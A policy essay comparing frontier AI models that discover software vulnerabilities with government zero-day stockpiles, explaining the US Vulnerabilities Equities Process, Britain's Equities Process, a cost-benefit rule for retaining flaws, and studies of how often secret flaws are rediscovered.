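# Frontier AI models as sources of zero-day exploits, compared with government exploit stockpiles and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

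## Zero-day exploits, government stockpiles and AI model weights

A zero-day exploit is code, or sometimes only a method, that takes advantage of a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and police use these exploits to break into computers, and some governments stockpile them. The United States uses an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), to decide which flaws to keep secret and which to report. Frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, can now find many unknown flaws and write exploits for them. Whether governments should treat such a model like a stockpile of exploits depends on how similar the two are.

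### From a mistake in the code to an installed patch

Suppose a small company sells a program that hospitals, town halls and ministries use to receive scanned documents. In 2015 one of its programmers leaves out a check on incoming files, and from then on a file built in a particular way can give its sender control of the receiving machine. Most bugs are only a nuisance, but this one is a vulnerability, meaning that someone could use it to make a system do what its owner does not want. Nobody notices it for eleven years. Flaws often go unnoticed that long. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's announcement of a programme to secure important software, includes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack.

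In 2026 a researcher finds the flaw. Until the company learns of it, the flaw is a zero-day, so called because the company has had zero days to patch it (Kenway and Garcia, 2021, *To Patch or Not to Patch*). The researcher does not yet have an exploit, the tool an attacker needs to break in, and building one can take much longer than finding the flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two steps. The first is making the program crash on demand, which proves that the attacker has located the flaw and understands what triggers it. The second is turning the crash into control of the machine, which may require chaining several flaws together on a well-defended system.

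Our researcher does not want to attack hospitals, and reports the flaw. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes details only after a fix or an agreed period, often 90 days. Anthropic sets itself shorter periods for flaws its own models find in other people's software. It aims to share details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out, unless it sees a strong security reason to do otherwise.

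The vendor then has to reproduce the problem, write a patch and release it. All of this takes people, who are in short supply. In the programme that Anthropic (2026) tracks on a public dashboard, outside security firms reproduce and grade many of the models' findings before a report goes to the software's maintainers, and this human check limits how fast the whole process can move. Flaws that have been found but not yet checked, reported or fixed form a backlog.

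A patch protects only the machines on which it has been installed. A hospital that has not installed the patch is in some ways worse off after its release, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Specialists call a flaw at this stage an N-day. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, and they found that language models can now do much of an exploit writer's work in hours. Medical devices and industrial control systems are often the last to be patched, since their owners can update them only during fixed maintenance periods.

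### Why a government keeps some flaws

Suppose the finder works for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and one of the ministries belongs to a rival state. The agency can read that ministry's documents as long as the vendor doesn't know about the flaw. If the agency tells the vendor, the patch will reach the ministry as well as the software's other users.

In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey, a researcher of cyber conflict, and Michael Daniel (2026) say that such operations serve to guard against international threats, steal secrets and disrupt adversaries. Police have other reasons to use flaws, such as opening a suspect's locked phone that they have a warrant to search. The charter of the VEP, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default but allows an exception where the government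 has an overriding interest in using a flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The government retains a flaw when it makes this exception, though the charter uses the word "restrict".

The government's public case for keeping software flaws secret dates from 2014. That April, a flaw named Heartbleed became public in OpenSSL, software that protects a large part of web traffic, and the NSA denied having known about it. Daniel (2014), the White House cybersecurity coordinator, then explained the White House's thinking in *Heartbleed*. In a passage excerpted on the Benton Institute's *Heartbleed* page, Daniel wrote that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up the chance to collect intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack. Daniel also wrote that building a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws while leaving the public unprotected would not serve national security.

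A hospital in Ohio runs the same program as the foreign ministry, so a patch that protects the hospital also closes the agency's way into the ministry. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, another country's researchers may still find it, or someone may steal the agency's exploit. In the meantime, the people at risk will include citizens of the agency's own country. Kenway and Garcia give the example of hackers based in China who used a zero-day in Microsoft's Exchange email servers to infect hundreds of thousands of systems. Healey and Daniel write that even the NSA's own hackers judged some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor.

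The flaws and exploits that a government keeps are its exploit stockpile. Most people seem to imagine that it is large. Fortune (2016) reported that Healey asked an audience at the Defcon hacker conference how many vulnerabilities the NSA held. Most raised their hands for hundreds and some for thousands, but nobody chose dozens. Healey told them that their guesses were too high. His estimate was an outsider's reconstruction and is ten years old, but a small stockpile is consistent with a process in which officials from several agencies argue about flaws one by one.

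### What model weights are

An AI model learns by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights. After training, the weights are stored in files that take up terabytes, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation. Its report on protecting weights focuses on them because they embody everything expensive about the model, including the computing power, data and research. Rebuilding the model from scratch would mean paying for all of that again, whereas someone with a copy of the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, or structure, which the weights themselves may reveal.

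Running the model does not use it up. The same copy can examine one release of a web browser and then the next, or, with enough computers, a thousand programs at once. Making another copy costs little more than the storage.

Most people use a frontier model by sending requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests, log them or close the account. Someone who has the model's weights can run it without these controls, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

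Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already found new vulnerabilities with one of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3. Dennison, a security specialist whose comments appear in SC Media UK, had seen a cheap open-weight model detect one class of flaw better than a leading commercial coding tool, but thought that no open-weight model came close to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, at producing working exploits.

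The weights also have no separate part that holds the hacking ability. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting flaws to its general ability to write code and reason about it, so the same file can be used to attack a hospital's software or to write and repair it. An exploit has hardly any peaceful use beyond testing, whereas locking away weights also takes a useful tool from people who have nothing to do with security.

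### A list of flaws and a capacity to find more

A stockpile is a list of particular flaws in particular products, and a patch can fix each one. When the document company learns of its flaw and releases a fix, the NSA's entry loses value as offices install the update. Even after a stockpile is stolen, then, an agency can respond by telling every vendor about the flaws in its products.

Model weights can be used to find more flaws. When a vendor patches a flaw, the agency's exploit for it stops working. Someone with the weights also loses that flaw, but they can run the model on the patched version, and then on a competitor's program, to look for others. If the weights are stolen, their owner can't tell vendors which flaws to fix, because nobody yet knows which ones the thief will find.

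Government stockpiles also depend on a source of new exploits, the skilled people who find flaws for an agency or sell them to it. An agency that discloses a flaw still has its staff, who can look for others. But such people are few, take years to train, can resign and cannot be duplicated quickly. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can avoid those limits by running many copies of the model. Other limits remain, because a model's raw findings still need checking and a program that many models have already searched may have fewer flaws left to find.

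A capacity is also harder to keep to oneself than a secret. The agency's entry is worth most while nobody else knows of the flaw, but a model remains useful to its holder when others have it too. The document company can run one on its own code and perhaps find the flaw before an attacker does. Anthropic built Project Glasswing on that hope, since the skill that makes a model dangerous also makes it good at finding flaws to repair. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends a good deal on the slow stages described above, checking and installing, which a better model does not automatically speed up.

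Someone who runs a capable model for a month and reports none of the flaws it finds ends the month with a stockpile. An AI company with a backlog of unreported flaws has both a model and a stockpile, even if it intends to report every flaw.

### Who holds the source, who uses it, and what happens to the flaws

Until recently, models found too few vulnerabilities to matter much outside research. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, dates the first unknown vulnerability discovered by a model to 2024, and for most of 2025 such finds were still reported in ones and tens. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands, and withheld the model from general release. The following month, Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using a model to find a zero-day, build an exploit and use it, as The Next Web reported. By the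 end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had concluded from data on disclosed and exploited flaws that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The finds now go beyond ordinary program bugs. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed that their models discovered weaknesses in widely used cryptography, according to Zorz's *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* (2026), although these do not affect the newer US standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

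The question of whether governments should treat model weights like an exploit stockpile combines three questions that a single agency used to settle largely by itself. The agency's staff found the flaws, held the exploits and used them, and the agency took part in deciding which flaws to disclose. With AI models, different parties can do each of these things, and a sensible rule for one may be a poor rule for another.

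Deciding who may hold the weights of a model that can produce zero-day exploits means deciding how well its developer must guard them, whether the developer may publish them, and whether a government should have its own copy.

People can use a model without having a copy of its weights, so a developer can keep the weights private and still give access to many people or only a few. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a group of partners that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Since October 2026 it has offered security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, for which they must qualify. The US government restricted access to the latest Mythos versions for a time with an export control directive, which has since been lifted, according to SC Media UK. It also uses the model itself.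 The Pentagon has confirmed that it uses Mythos to find and patch flaws in government systems, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

A company whose model finds flaws faces the same choices as the finder of the invented flaw, but for many more flaws. Companies have written their own rules for handling them. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced a policy for reporting flaws in other people's software, because the company expected AI to make such reports more necessary. Anthropic has loosened its terms so that Glasswing partners may share findings with other firms, government agencies, maintainers and the public. The US government has a coordination programme for AI-found flaws called Gold Eagle. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts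 said the programme's promises were overblown, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

The VEP is a much older but narrower answer to this last question. Its charter applies when the US government itself learns of a new vulnerability, and it does not address who may hold or use the model that found it.

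## How the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides

Officials in Washington call an agency's stake in a decision its equity. In the document company's case, the NSA has an equity in keeping the flaw secret, and the Department of Homeland Security has an equity in getting it patched. The VEP requires agencies with opposing equities to decide together by set deadlines, so that the agency that found the flaw does not decide alone.

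### From a secret agreement to a public charter

The process goes back to NSPD-54, a directive that President George W. Bush signed in January 2008. It ordered several departments to write a joint plan for using the government's offensive capabilities to help defend American computer systems. Schwartz and Knake (2016), who had both worked on cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council, describe the result in *Government’s Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*. The planners recommended a procedure for weighing offensive and defensive interests, because a newly found flaw could matter to both the government's attackers and its defenders. A working group under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, drafted the procedure, and it took effect on February 16, 2010.

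The process then saw little use. Daniel recalled that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, and that its reviews were not reaching the NSC (Zero Day, *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*). In December 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks had raised questions about the government's purchases of zero-days, a presidential review group recommended that the government generally get such flaws patched quickly. The group would have allowed their use for intelligence only in rare cases, briefly, and after review by senior officials from all the relevant departments. Its report did not mention that a process already existed.

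The VEP became widely known in 2014, after Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had been exploiting the Heartbleed flaw. To rebut the report, the White House had to explain how it decided whether to disclose flaws. Daniel listed nine questions to put to any agency that wanted to withhold one, including how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it could get it some other way, and whether it could use the flaw for a short time and then disclose it. He added that there were "no hard and fast rules". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, requested the documents behind this statement and then sued for them. In 2015 and 2016 it obtained a heavily redacted copy of the 2010 policy, in which even the membership of the deciding board was secret.

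The government published a replacement for its 2010 policy on November 15, 2017. By then, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked a collection of NSA exploits. Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017), in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, welcomed the new charter's release as a long-needed step away from blanket secrecy. The charter named the board's members and made the public's interest in cybersecurity its primary focus, whereas the 2010 policy referred to the best interest of government missions. However, the charter's section on how the board makes decisions keeps the older wording.

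### One flaw, step by step

Suppose an NSA analyst has just found the flaw in the document program. The VEP charter applies only to flaws that are both newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw is "newly discovered" if the government has found it since February 16, 2010, though agencies may submit older flaws too. A flaw counts as publicly known as soon as the vendor is aware of it, even if the vendor hasn't disclosed or fixed it. If a researcher had already reported this flaw to the vendor and the vendor had done nothing, the NSA could exploit it without VEP review. The process also excludes misconfigured devices and devices whose makers built in no security.

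The company doesn't know about this flaw, so it qualifies for the process. The NSA must notify the VEP's secretariat "as soon as is practicable". It describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends either disclosure or retention. The charter sets no deadline in days for this step, so the agency that found a flaw has some time to study it before other agencies hear of it.

The NSA also serves as the secretariat, under the authority of the Secretary of Defense. It passes submissions to the other agencies, organises their discussions, keeps the records and writes an annual report. The charter requires it to stay neutral and independent in this role, and the VEP's director at the NSC can give the job to another agency if that agency's head agrees. In the case of the document program's flaw, however, the NSA found the flaw, argues for retaining it and keeps the records.

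Within one business day of acknowledging the submission, the secretariat alerts a contact at each participating agency and asks whether the agency has an equity. Agencies then have five business days to claim an equity and to accept or oppose the recommendation. If, for example, the NSA proposes retention and Homeland Security objects, NSA experts have seven business days to discuss it with Homeland Security and the secretariat. If they cannot agree, they write up the options for the Equities Review Board (ERB).

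The ERB meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. Its members are the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. Justice's representation includes the FBI, Homeland Security's includes the Secret Service, and Defense's includes Cyber Command and both sides of the NSA, which protect systems and break into them respectively. No one outside the government is a member. The Department of Health and Human Services, which might be expected to represent hospitals, is not a member, but any agency that can show a stake in a particular flaw may take part.

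When the agencies with a stake in a vulnerability agree, the board approves their recommendation. Otherwise it seeks a consensus, and votes if it can't reach one. The 2010 policy required a majority, but the 2017 charter does not specify what share of votes is needed. The vote breakdowns are secret. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, complained to Zero Day that the public cannot tell how many decisions are unanimous or how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

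An agency with an equity in the flaw has five business days to contest the board's decision. The dispute then goes through the NSC's usual process for resolving disagreements between departments. The flaw stays secret during the appeal whether the board voted to disclose or retain it, so hospitals that use the affected software remain exposed throughout.

After a final decision to disclose, the agency that found the flaw tells the vendor, within seven business days when possible. The agency is supposed to follow up so that the ERB can judge whether the vendor is doing enough. If the vendor acts too slowly, the government may take other steps to protect users. Without an appeal, a disputed flaw takes around two months to reach the vendor if each period runs its full length, one after another, and the talks break down just after an ERB meeting.

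If the board decides to retain the flaw, it must review the case every year until it discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes public, or something else removes the danger. The review happens sooner if an agency catches someone maliciously exploiting the flaw. The agency must report this at once, and discussions begin no later than the next business day. This is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on the government noticing the attack. A careful intruder who finds the same flaw in the document program and uses it against a few town halls may go unnoticed for years.

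### What the agencies weigh

Annex B of the charter sets out the questions that are meant to guide these decisions, in four groups.

| Group | What the agencies ask |
|---|---|
| Defensive | How widely do people use the product, and how much do they rely on it? How likely are attackers to find the flaw, and what would they gain? Is there a workaround? Would the vendor write a patch, and how many users would install it? |
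| Intelligence, law enforcement and operational | What has the flaw yielded so far, and what might it yield? Does it work against high-priority targets? Are there other ways to get the same result? Would disclosure reveal sources or methods? |
| Commercial | What would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw came out? |
| International partnership | What would happen to its relations with other countries? |

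The defensive questions are the most numerous, but the charter doesn't weight any of the questions, so their number is weak evidence that defense matters most. The commercial and international groups have one question each, and both concern embarrassment to the government itself. A vendor's losses when its customers are hacked therefore have to be considered under the defensive heading.

The answers to some of the defensive questions can count against disclosure. Officials consider whether enough users would install a patch to make up for what attackers would learn about the flaw from it. They also consider what share of vulnerable systems will stay unpatched for more than a year, or forever. If most hospitals update the document program once a year and the ministry's hackers have shown no sign of knowing about the flaw, even an official with no interest in espionage could hesitate to publish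 a fix.

Annex B of the charter includes most of Daniel's nine questions from 2014 in some form. It omits the question about using a flaw briefly before disclosing it, although the charter elsewhere describes retention as temporary.

The charter calls for repeatable methods that let officials evaluate risks and benefits as objectively as possible, but it is doubtful how objective they can be. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and was a senior security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. Microsoft may know how many of its direct customers run vulnerable code. It has much more trouble finding out which other companies have built that code into medical devices or banking machines, and government officials presumably know less than Microsoft does.

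The board can also choose an option between disclosure and retention. The charter lets the government send protective advice to certain organisations without revealing the flaw, limit its own use of the flaw, inform US and allied government bodies at a classified level, or inform the vendor by "indirect means", a term the charter does not explain. For the document program, the board might let the NSA keep its way into the ministry while federal offices quietly switch off the vulnerable feature. This would protect the federal offices, but it would not protect the hospital in Ohio unless someone found a way to warn it without revealing the flaw.

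### Flaws that never reach the board

The charter allows agencies to exclude some flaws from the review because of partner agreements or sensitive operations. The details are in Annex C, which is classified. An agency that uses an exception keeps its own record of the flaw and reports it directly to the ERB's chair. The other members learn only how many flaws each agency has excluded.

The exception for partner agreements matters because governments buy flaws as well as find them. If the NSA had bought the document program's flaw from a broker under a non-disclosure agreement, the flaw could have stayed outside the process. So could a flaw that a foreign government shared on condition of secrecy. Zero Day points out that a seller has a reason to insist on such an agreement when it hopes to sell the flaw to other customers too. The exception can therefore cover a flaw that several buyers hold,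 even though that flaw is more likely to be used against Americans than one that only the NSA knows about. Schwartz and Knake wanted to forbid agencies from signing these agreements and argued that sellers should give the government exclusive rights, including the right to disclose.

Agencies sometimes kept a method out of the process even before the 2017 charter. For example, the FBI chose not to submit the technique it used to open a San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, according to FCW's *Ex-White House officials call for reform of zero-day disclosures* (2016).

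A different exclusion covers flaws that government staff find during security research or incident response and intend to disclose quickly. These go to the vendor without a board decision, which seems harmless because a review could only have delayed disclosure. The VEP's figures therefore do not include every flaw the government reports to vendors.

### Thirty-nine disclosures

For years the main public figure was the percentage of flaws disclosed, which was given in several versions, all without counts. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, said that the NSA had historically disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws it discovered, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). Admiral Michael Rogers, then head of the NSA, had gone further in 2014, saying that the agency shared the greatest number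 of its finds "by orders of magnitude". Taken literally, that would be 99 percent or more. Zero Day gives the government's claim as more than 90 percent of the flaws that go through VEP review, which is a different measure because it omits flaws excluded from review.

The first counts appeared in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Wyden published as the Biden administration was ending. In fiscal 2023, which ended on September 30, 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public through the VEP. Of these, 29 were new submissions. The other ten dated from earlier years, when the board had decided to keep them secret.

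The appendix lists the number of those flaws that vendors had patched as unknown, because the intelligence agencies do not collect this information. Yet under the charter, the agency that discloses a flaw should follow up with the vendor, and the board should judge the vendor's response. Either the follow-up does not happen consistently or nobody adds up the results, so the government cannot show how much security its disclosures have produced.

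It also falls short of what Congress asked for. The appendix cites "Section 6270" of Public Law 116-92 as the source of the reporting duty, a misprint for section 6720, as the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* confirms. The law requires a classified report to the congressional intelligence committees that gives the number of flaws agencies submitted, the number disclosed, and the number excluded from review, by category. The unclassified appendix need only give the number disclosed and how many of those are known to be patched. Committee members can therefore estimate how many flaws the board kept in a given year, but the public cannot.

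If the board disclosed 90 percent of new submissions in fiscal 2023, its 29 disclosures imply about 32 submissions and only about three flaws kept. At that rate, the ten older flaws it released equal more than three years of retentions, which would fit a small stockpile with a fair amount of turnover. But the 90 percent figure is an old claim that nobody outside can check, and the estimate leaves out every flaw that came in under an exception. The public also does not know how long the government had held the ten older flaws or why the board changed its mind. If it released them because someone else had begun to exploit them, that would be useful evidence about how often outsiders find flaws the government is keeping secret.

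A percentage also gives every flaw equal weight. An agency could disclose nine minor bugs it had no use for, keep one that gives access to most of the world's phones, and truthfully report a disclosure rate of 90 percent.

No appendix for a year after 2023 appears to be public as of early December 2026. The law requires a report every calendar year, and since 2022 it has required the director of national intelligence to publish the unclassified part. Appendices for the years before 2023 are also missing, although Zero Day says they have been required since 2018.

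The charter seems to be unchanged since 2017, though some of the people and posts around it have changed. *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* recounts that the White House eliminated the job of cybersecurity coordinator in 2018. The charter had named that official as the VEP's director, but it allows for an "equivalent successor". In September 2026, Healey and Daniel were still pressing for changes to the process because of the flood of flaws they expect from AI.

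Only the reporting duty is law, so a president could rewrite the rest of the process without asking Congress. An intelligence agency that significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit must tell the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days, but nobody has to tell the public. Healey told Zero Day that the Trump administration might decide the government was disclosing too many flaws and make withholding them the default.

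### Too weak, or harmful in itself

The main arguments over the VEP date from 2016, when outsiders had only Daniel's statement and the redacted policy to work from. Schwartz and Knake thought that the process was working well but could easily lapse again, as it had after 2010. The policy was only an agreement among agencies, with few consequences for any that didn't take part. They asked for an executive order to bind the agencies, public criteria, a clear procedure, regular review of retained flaws and an annual public report. They also wanted to move the secretariat from the NSA to Homeland Security. The NSA's defensive directorate had run the secretariat, but the agency was then merging that directorate with its signals intelligence side. Even if the NSA managed the process fairly, it would appear to have a conflict of interest.

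Hennessey (2016), in *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy*, found some of these proposals useful and others counterproductive. The 2017 charter adopted many of them, publishing the criteria and procedure and requiring annual review. But it remained a policy rather than an executive order, left the secretariat at the NSA, and kept the exception for partner agreements. The public report that eventually followed omits the number of retained flaws and the average time to disclosure, both of which Schwartz and Knake had requested.

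Aitel and Tait (2016) opposed the VEP entirely in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*. Aitel had founded the security company Immunity, and Tait had worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They argued that the process damages intelligence work while adding very little security. Russia and China do not restrict their own hackers this way, they wrote, and most US breaches do not involve zero-days. Fixing one flaw at a time barely hinders an attacker who can look for another in the same program. They conceded that the benefit might be real if the NSA handed over hundreds of flaws at once. At a conference that October, Aitel called the process "a PR sham", according to The CyberWire's *The Vulnerabilities Equity Program*.

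Their best point is that a patch can expose past intrusions. Suppose the NSA has been reading the ministry's documents for two years and then reports the flaw. The vendor issues a fix, and the ministry's security staff learn what an attack through that flaw looks like. If they have recorded their network traffic, they can search it for the same pattern, find the NSA's intrusion and perhaps trace the other tools the agency left behind. The charter addresses this problem in Annex B, which lists whether disclosure would reveal sources or methods as a consideration. The problem matters most in the annual reviews, because by then the agency has usually used the flaw.

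Aitel and Tait wrote that properly understanding hundreds of flaws a year would take thousands of experts. That complaint looks weaker now, because the fiscal 2023 figures suggest the board deals with dozens, unless it keeps far more flaws secret than officials have claimed or many never reach it.

The two camps also disagree about how easily an agency can replace an exploit. Schwartz and Knake thought that when the board retains a flaw, work should begin at once on finding a replacement, so that the agency can disclose the first one sooner. With enough money for research, agencies would use each flaw briefly and then report it, making the software that everyone depends on safer. Aitel and Tait call this kind of time limit a "mindbogglingly terrible idea". An agency needs about two years to make full use of a new flaw, they write, and the few people who can build reliable exploits take so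 long to train that extra money cannot quickly produce more of them. If they are right about the supply of skilled people, agencies would lose a great deal of intelligence by disclosing flaws early. If exploits became easy to replace, most of that loss would disappear, but disclosure could still expose past operations.

Joyce defended the charter on its release, in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*. Joyce argued that the government had to keep some flaws to pursue highly capable adversaries whom it might otherwise never detect, and that weighing the risks case by case was better than always disclosing or always withholding. Joyce also claimed that no other nation had a process as "advanced, meticulous and transparent" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2017). The claim was fair at the time, since few governments had published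 anything on the subject, but it did not address Aitel and Tait, who doubted whether the decisions improved security. Publishing the rules does not settle that question, and it is hard to see what could while nobody counts the patches.

### The British process

GCHQ and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), announced Britain's version, the Equities Process, a year later, on November 29, 2018 (GCHQ and NCSC, 2018). As in the United States, the default is disclosure. A technical panel drawn from the intelligence agencies examines each flaw, followed by an Equity Board whose chair usually comes from the NCSC, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* reports that the process ends with the NCSC's chief executive, and ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats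 from global community* reports that every decision is reviewed within twelve months. Fewer outsiders take part than in Washington. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a response from an alliance of technology companies, objected that the decision-makers came almost exclusively from the intelligence community. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, thought this closeness was useful because, if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the spies would still look for flaws but the defenders would see fewer of them. Britain has a stronger outside check, however. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees how public bodies use surveillance powers, first reviewed the process at the request of GCHQ's director and has done so under formal regulations since December 8, 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. The commissioner's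 office observed an Equity Board meeting in 2019. Schwartz and Knake had asked for something similar in the United States, with audits by inspectors general and the federal privacy board, but the 2017 charter provides for no independent audit.

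## When keeping a vulnerability secret is worth the risk

Annex B of the VEP charter does not assign weights to its questions, but most of them help compare a flaw's value to the government each year with the risk of keeping it secret for that year.

### A rule for keeping or disclosing

Keeping a flaw for another year makes sense while

V > p × H + q × L

V is the yearly value of using the flaw. For the document program, V is the value of what the NSA learns from the ministry's files and could not learn another way. If the agency has five other routes into the same ministry, V is low no matter how interesting the files are.

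The probability of rediscovery, p, is the chance that someone else independently finds the flaw during the year. H is the harm that follows, and it depends heavily on who the second finder is. A contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a debate on a security mailing list, pointed out that a well-meaning finder sends a duplicate report, whereas a malicious one attacks. H has to average over both cases and should count only the harm that disclosure would have prevented, which excludes harm to a hospital that never installs updates.

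Most flaws never lead to an attack. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, according to CyberScoop. The rate for all flaws was about the same. But an agency keeps flaws because they are useful for breaking into systems, so a retained flaw is probably much more likely than average to be exploited.

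The last two terms cover leaks, where q is the chance that someone steals or publishes the agency's exploit within the year and L is the harm that would cause. L is usually larger than H because a thief gets a working exploit and perhaps a whole collection, as the Shadow Brokers did.

The rule still leaves out the harm disclosure does when a patch helps attackers break into machines that nobody has updated. This harm favours secrecy only to the extent that waiting would reduce it. If half the hospitals will replace the document program next year, fewer of them will be exposed when a delayed patch comes out. If they will be just as slow to update next year, waiting only postpones the harm. The rule becomes V + S > p × H + q × L, where S is the patch-related harm that a year's delay avoids.

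Suppose that reading the ministry's documents is worth $10 million a year, that a rediscovery would do $100 million of harm on average, and that a leak has a 1 percent yearly chance of doing $200 million of harm. Suppose also that waiting would not make the eventual patch safer. The expected loss from a leak is then $2 million a year, so the NSA should keep the flaw if p, the yearly chance of rediscovery, is below 8 percent and disclose it if p is higher. These amounts are invented, and nobody can really price a ministry's files, but the example shows how much the decision can depend on p, which two groups of researchers tried to measure in 2017.

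### RAND's 207 exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), used data from a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits, identified only by the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its collection is a reasonable stand-in for a state's. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and excluded another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

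Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had become public and then made two calculations. One was a survival analysis of the 127 exploits with suitable dates and a clear status. Medical researchers use this method to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after BUSBY found it, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter stayed secret for about 18 months or less, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years.

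The report's other calculation assumes that an owner goes through the stockpile once a year and discards every exploit whose flaw has become public. In the median year, 5.76 percent of the stockpile would be discarded, but the share varied widely from year to year, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. The share also depends on how often the owner checks. It is 0.87 percent per check if the owner checks every 90 days, and about 40 percent if the owner checks only once, after 14 years.

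RAND's two main figures do not fit together well. An average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13 percent of flaws become public each year if the risk is constant, as Ablon and Bogart assumed when they estimated that average. This is more than twice RAND's yearly figure of 5.7 percent. Some of the gap exists because the 5.7 percent is a median, which a few very bad years hardly change. The yearly calculation also included flaws whose status was uncertain or that a rewrite of the program had removed, while the survival analysis left them out. The 5.7 percent figure is therefore probably too low as an estimate of the yearly risk to a typical flaw.

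The study also measured how long BUSBY took to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The median was 22 days, and 71 percent took a month or less, though one took 955 days. These times exclude the search for the flaw, which researchers told RAND usually takes longer. Of the nine exploits BUSBY had bought from outsiders, seven became public, after 1.4 years on average. The sample is very small, but the result fits the worry that a seller may not be the only person who knows about a flaw.

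Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concluded that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, a board acting in good faith would hardly ever vote to disclose flaws from the NSA's stockpile. Yet officials say that the government discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it finds. Both could be true if most of those flaws are useless for spying, because then the value of keeping them secret is close to zero and even a small risk outweighs it.

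### Duplicate reports in public records

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined the bug records of four open-source projects and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it separately. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7 percent) had been rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. It was 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, but that sample had only 57 flaws, and the project's records credit only one of the two parties that found Heartbleed.

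These are the corrected figures, from October 2017. The July version used more than 4,300 flaws and put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 percent, as Naked Security reported. The authors then found that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automated testing system reporting the same bug repeatedly, or from one person reporting it twice. They also withdrew an estimate that rediscovery of the NSA's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

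The main weakness of this method is that people have little reason to report a flaw after its patch comes out. Herr and colleagues could therefore see rediscovery only between the first report and the fix, which for some open-source projects may be as little as a week. Only 10 of Chrome's 195 rediscoveries came more than six months after the original report. A flaw that a government keeps secret has no such cut-off, so other people can keep looking for it for years. Criminals and foreign agencies also do not report the flaws they find. Both problems make the true rate higher than the measured one. However, the measured rate could also overstate rediscovery of stockpiled flaws, because companies pay outsiders to search these products and many of the reported flaws may be easier to find than the ones a spy agency would want.

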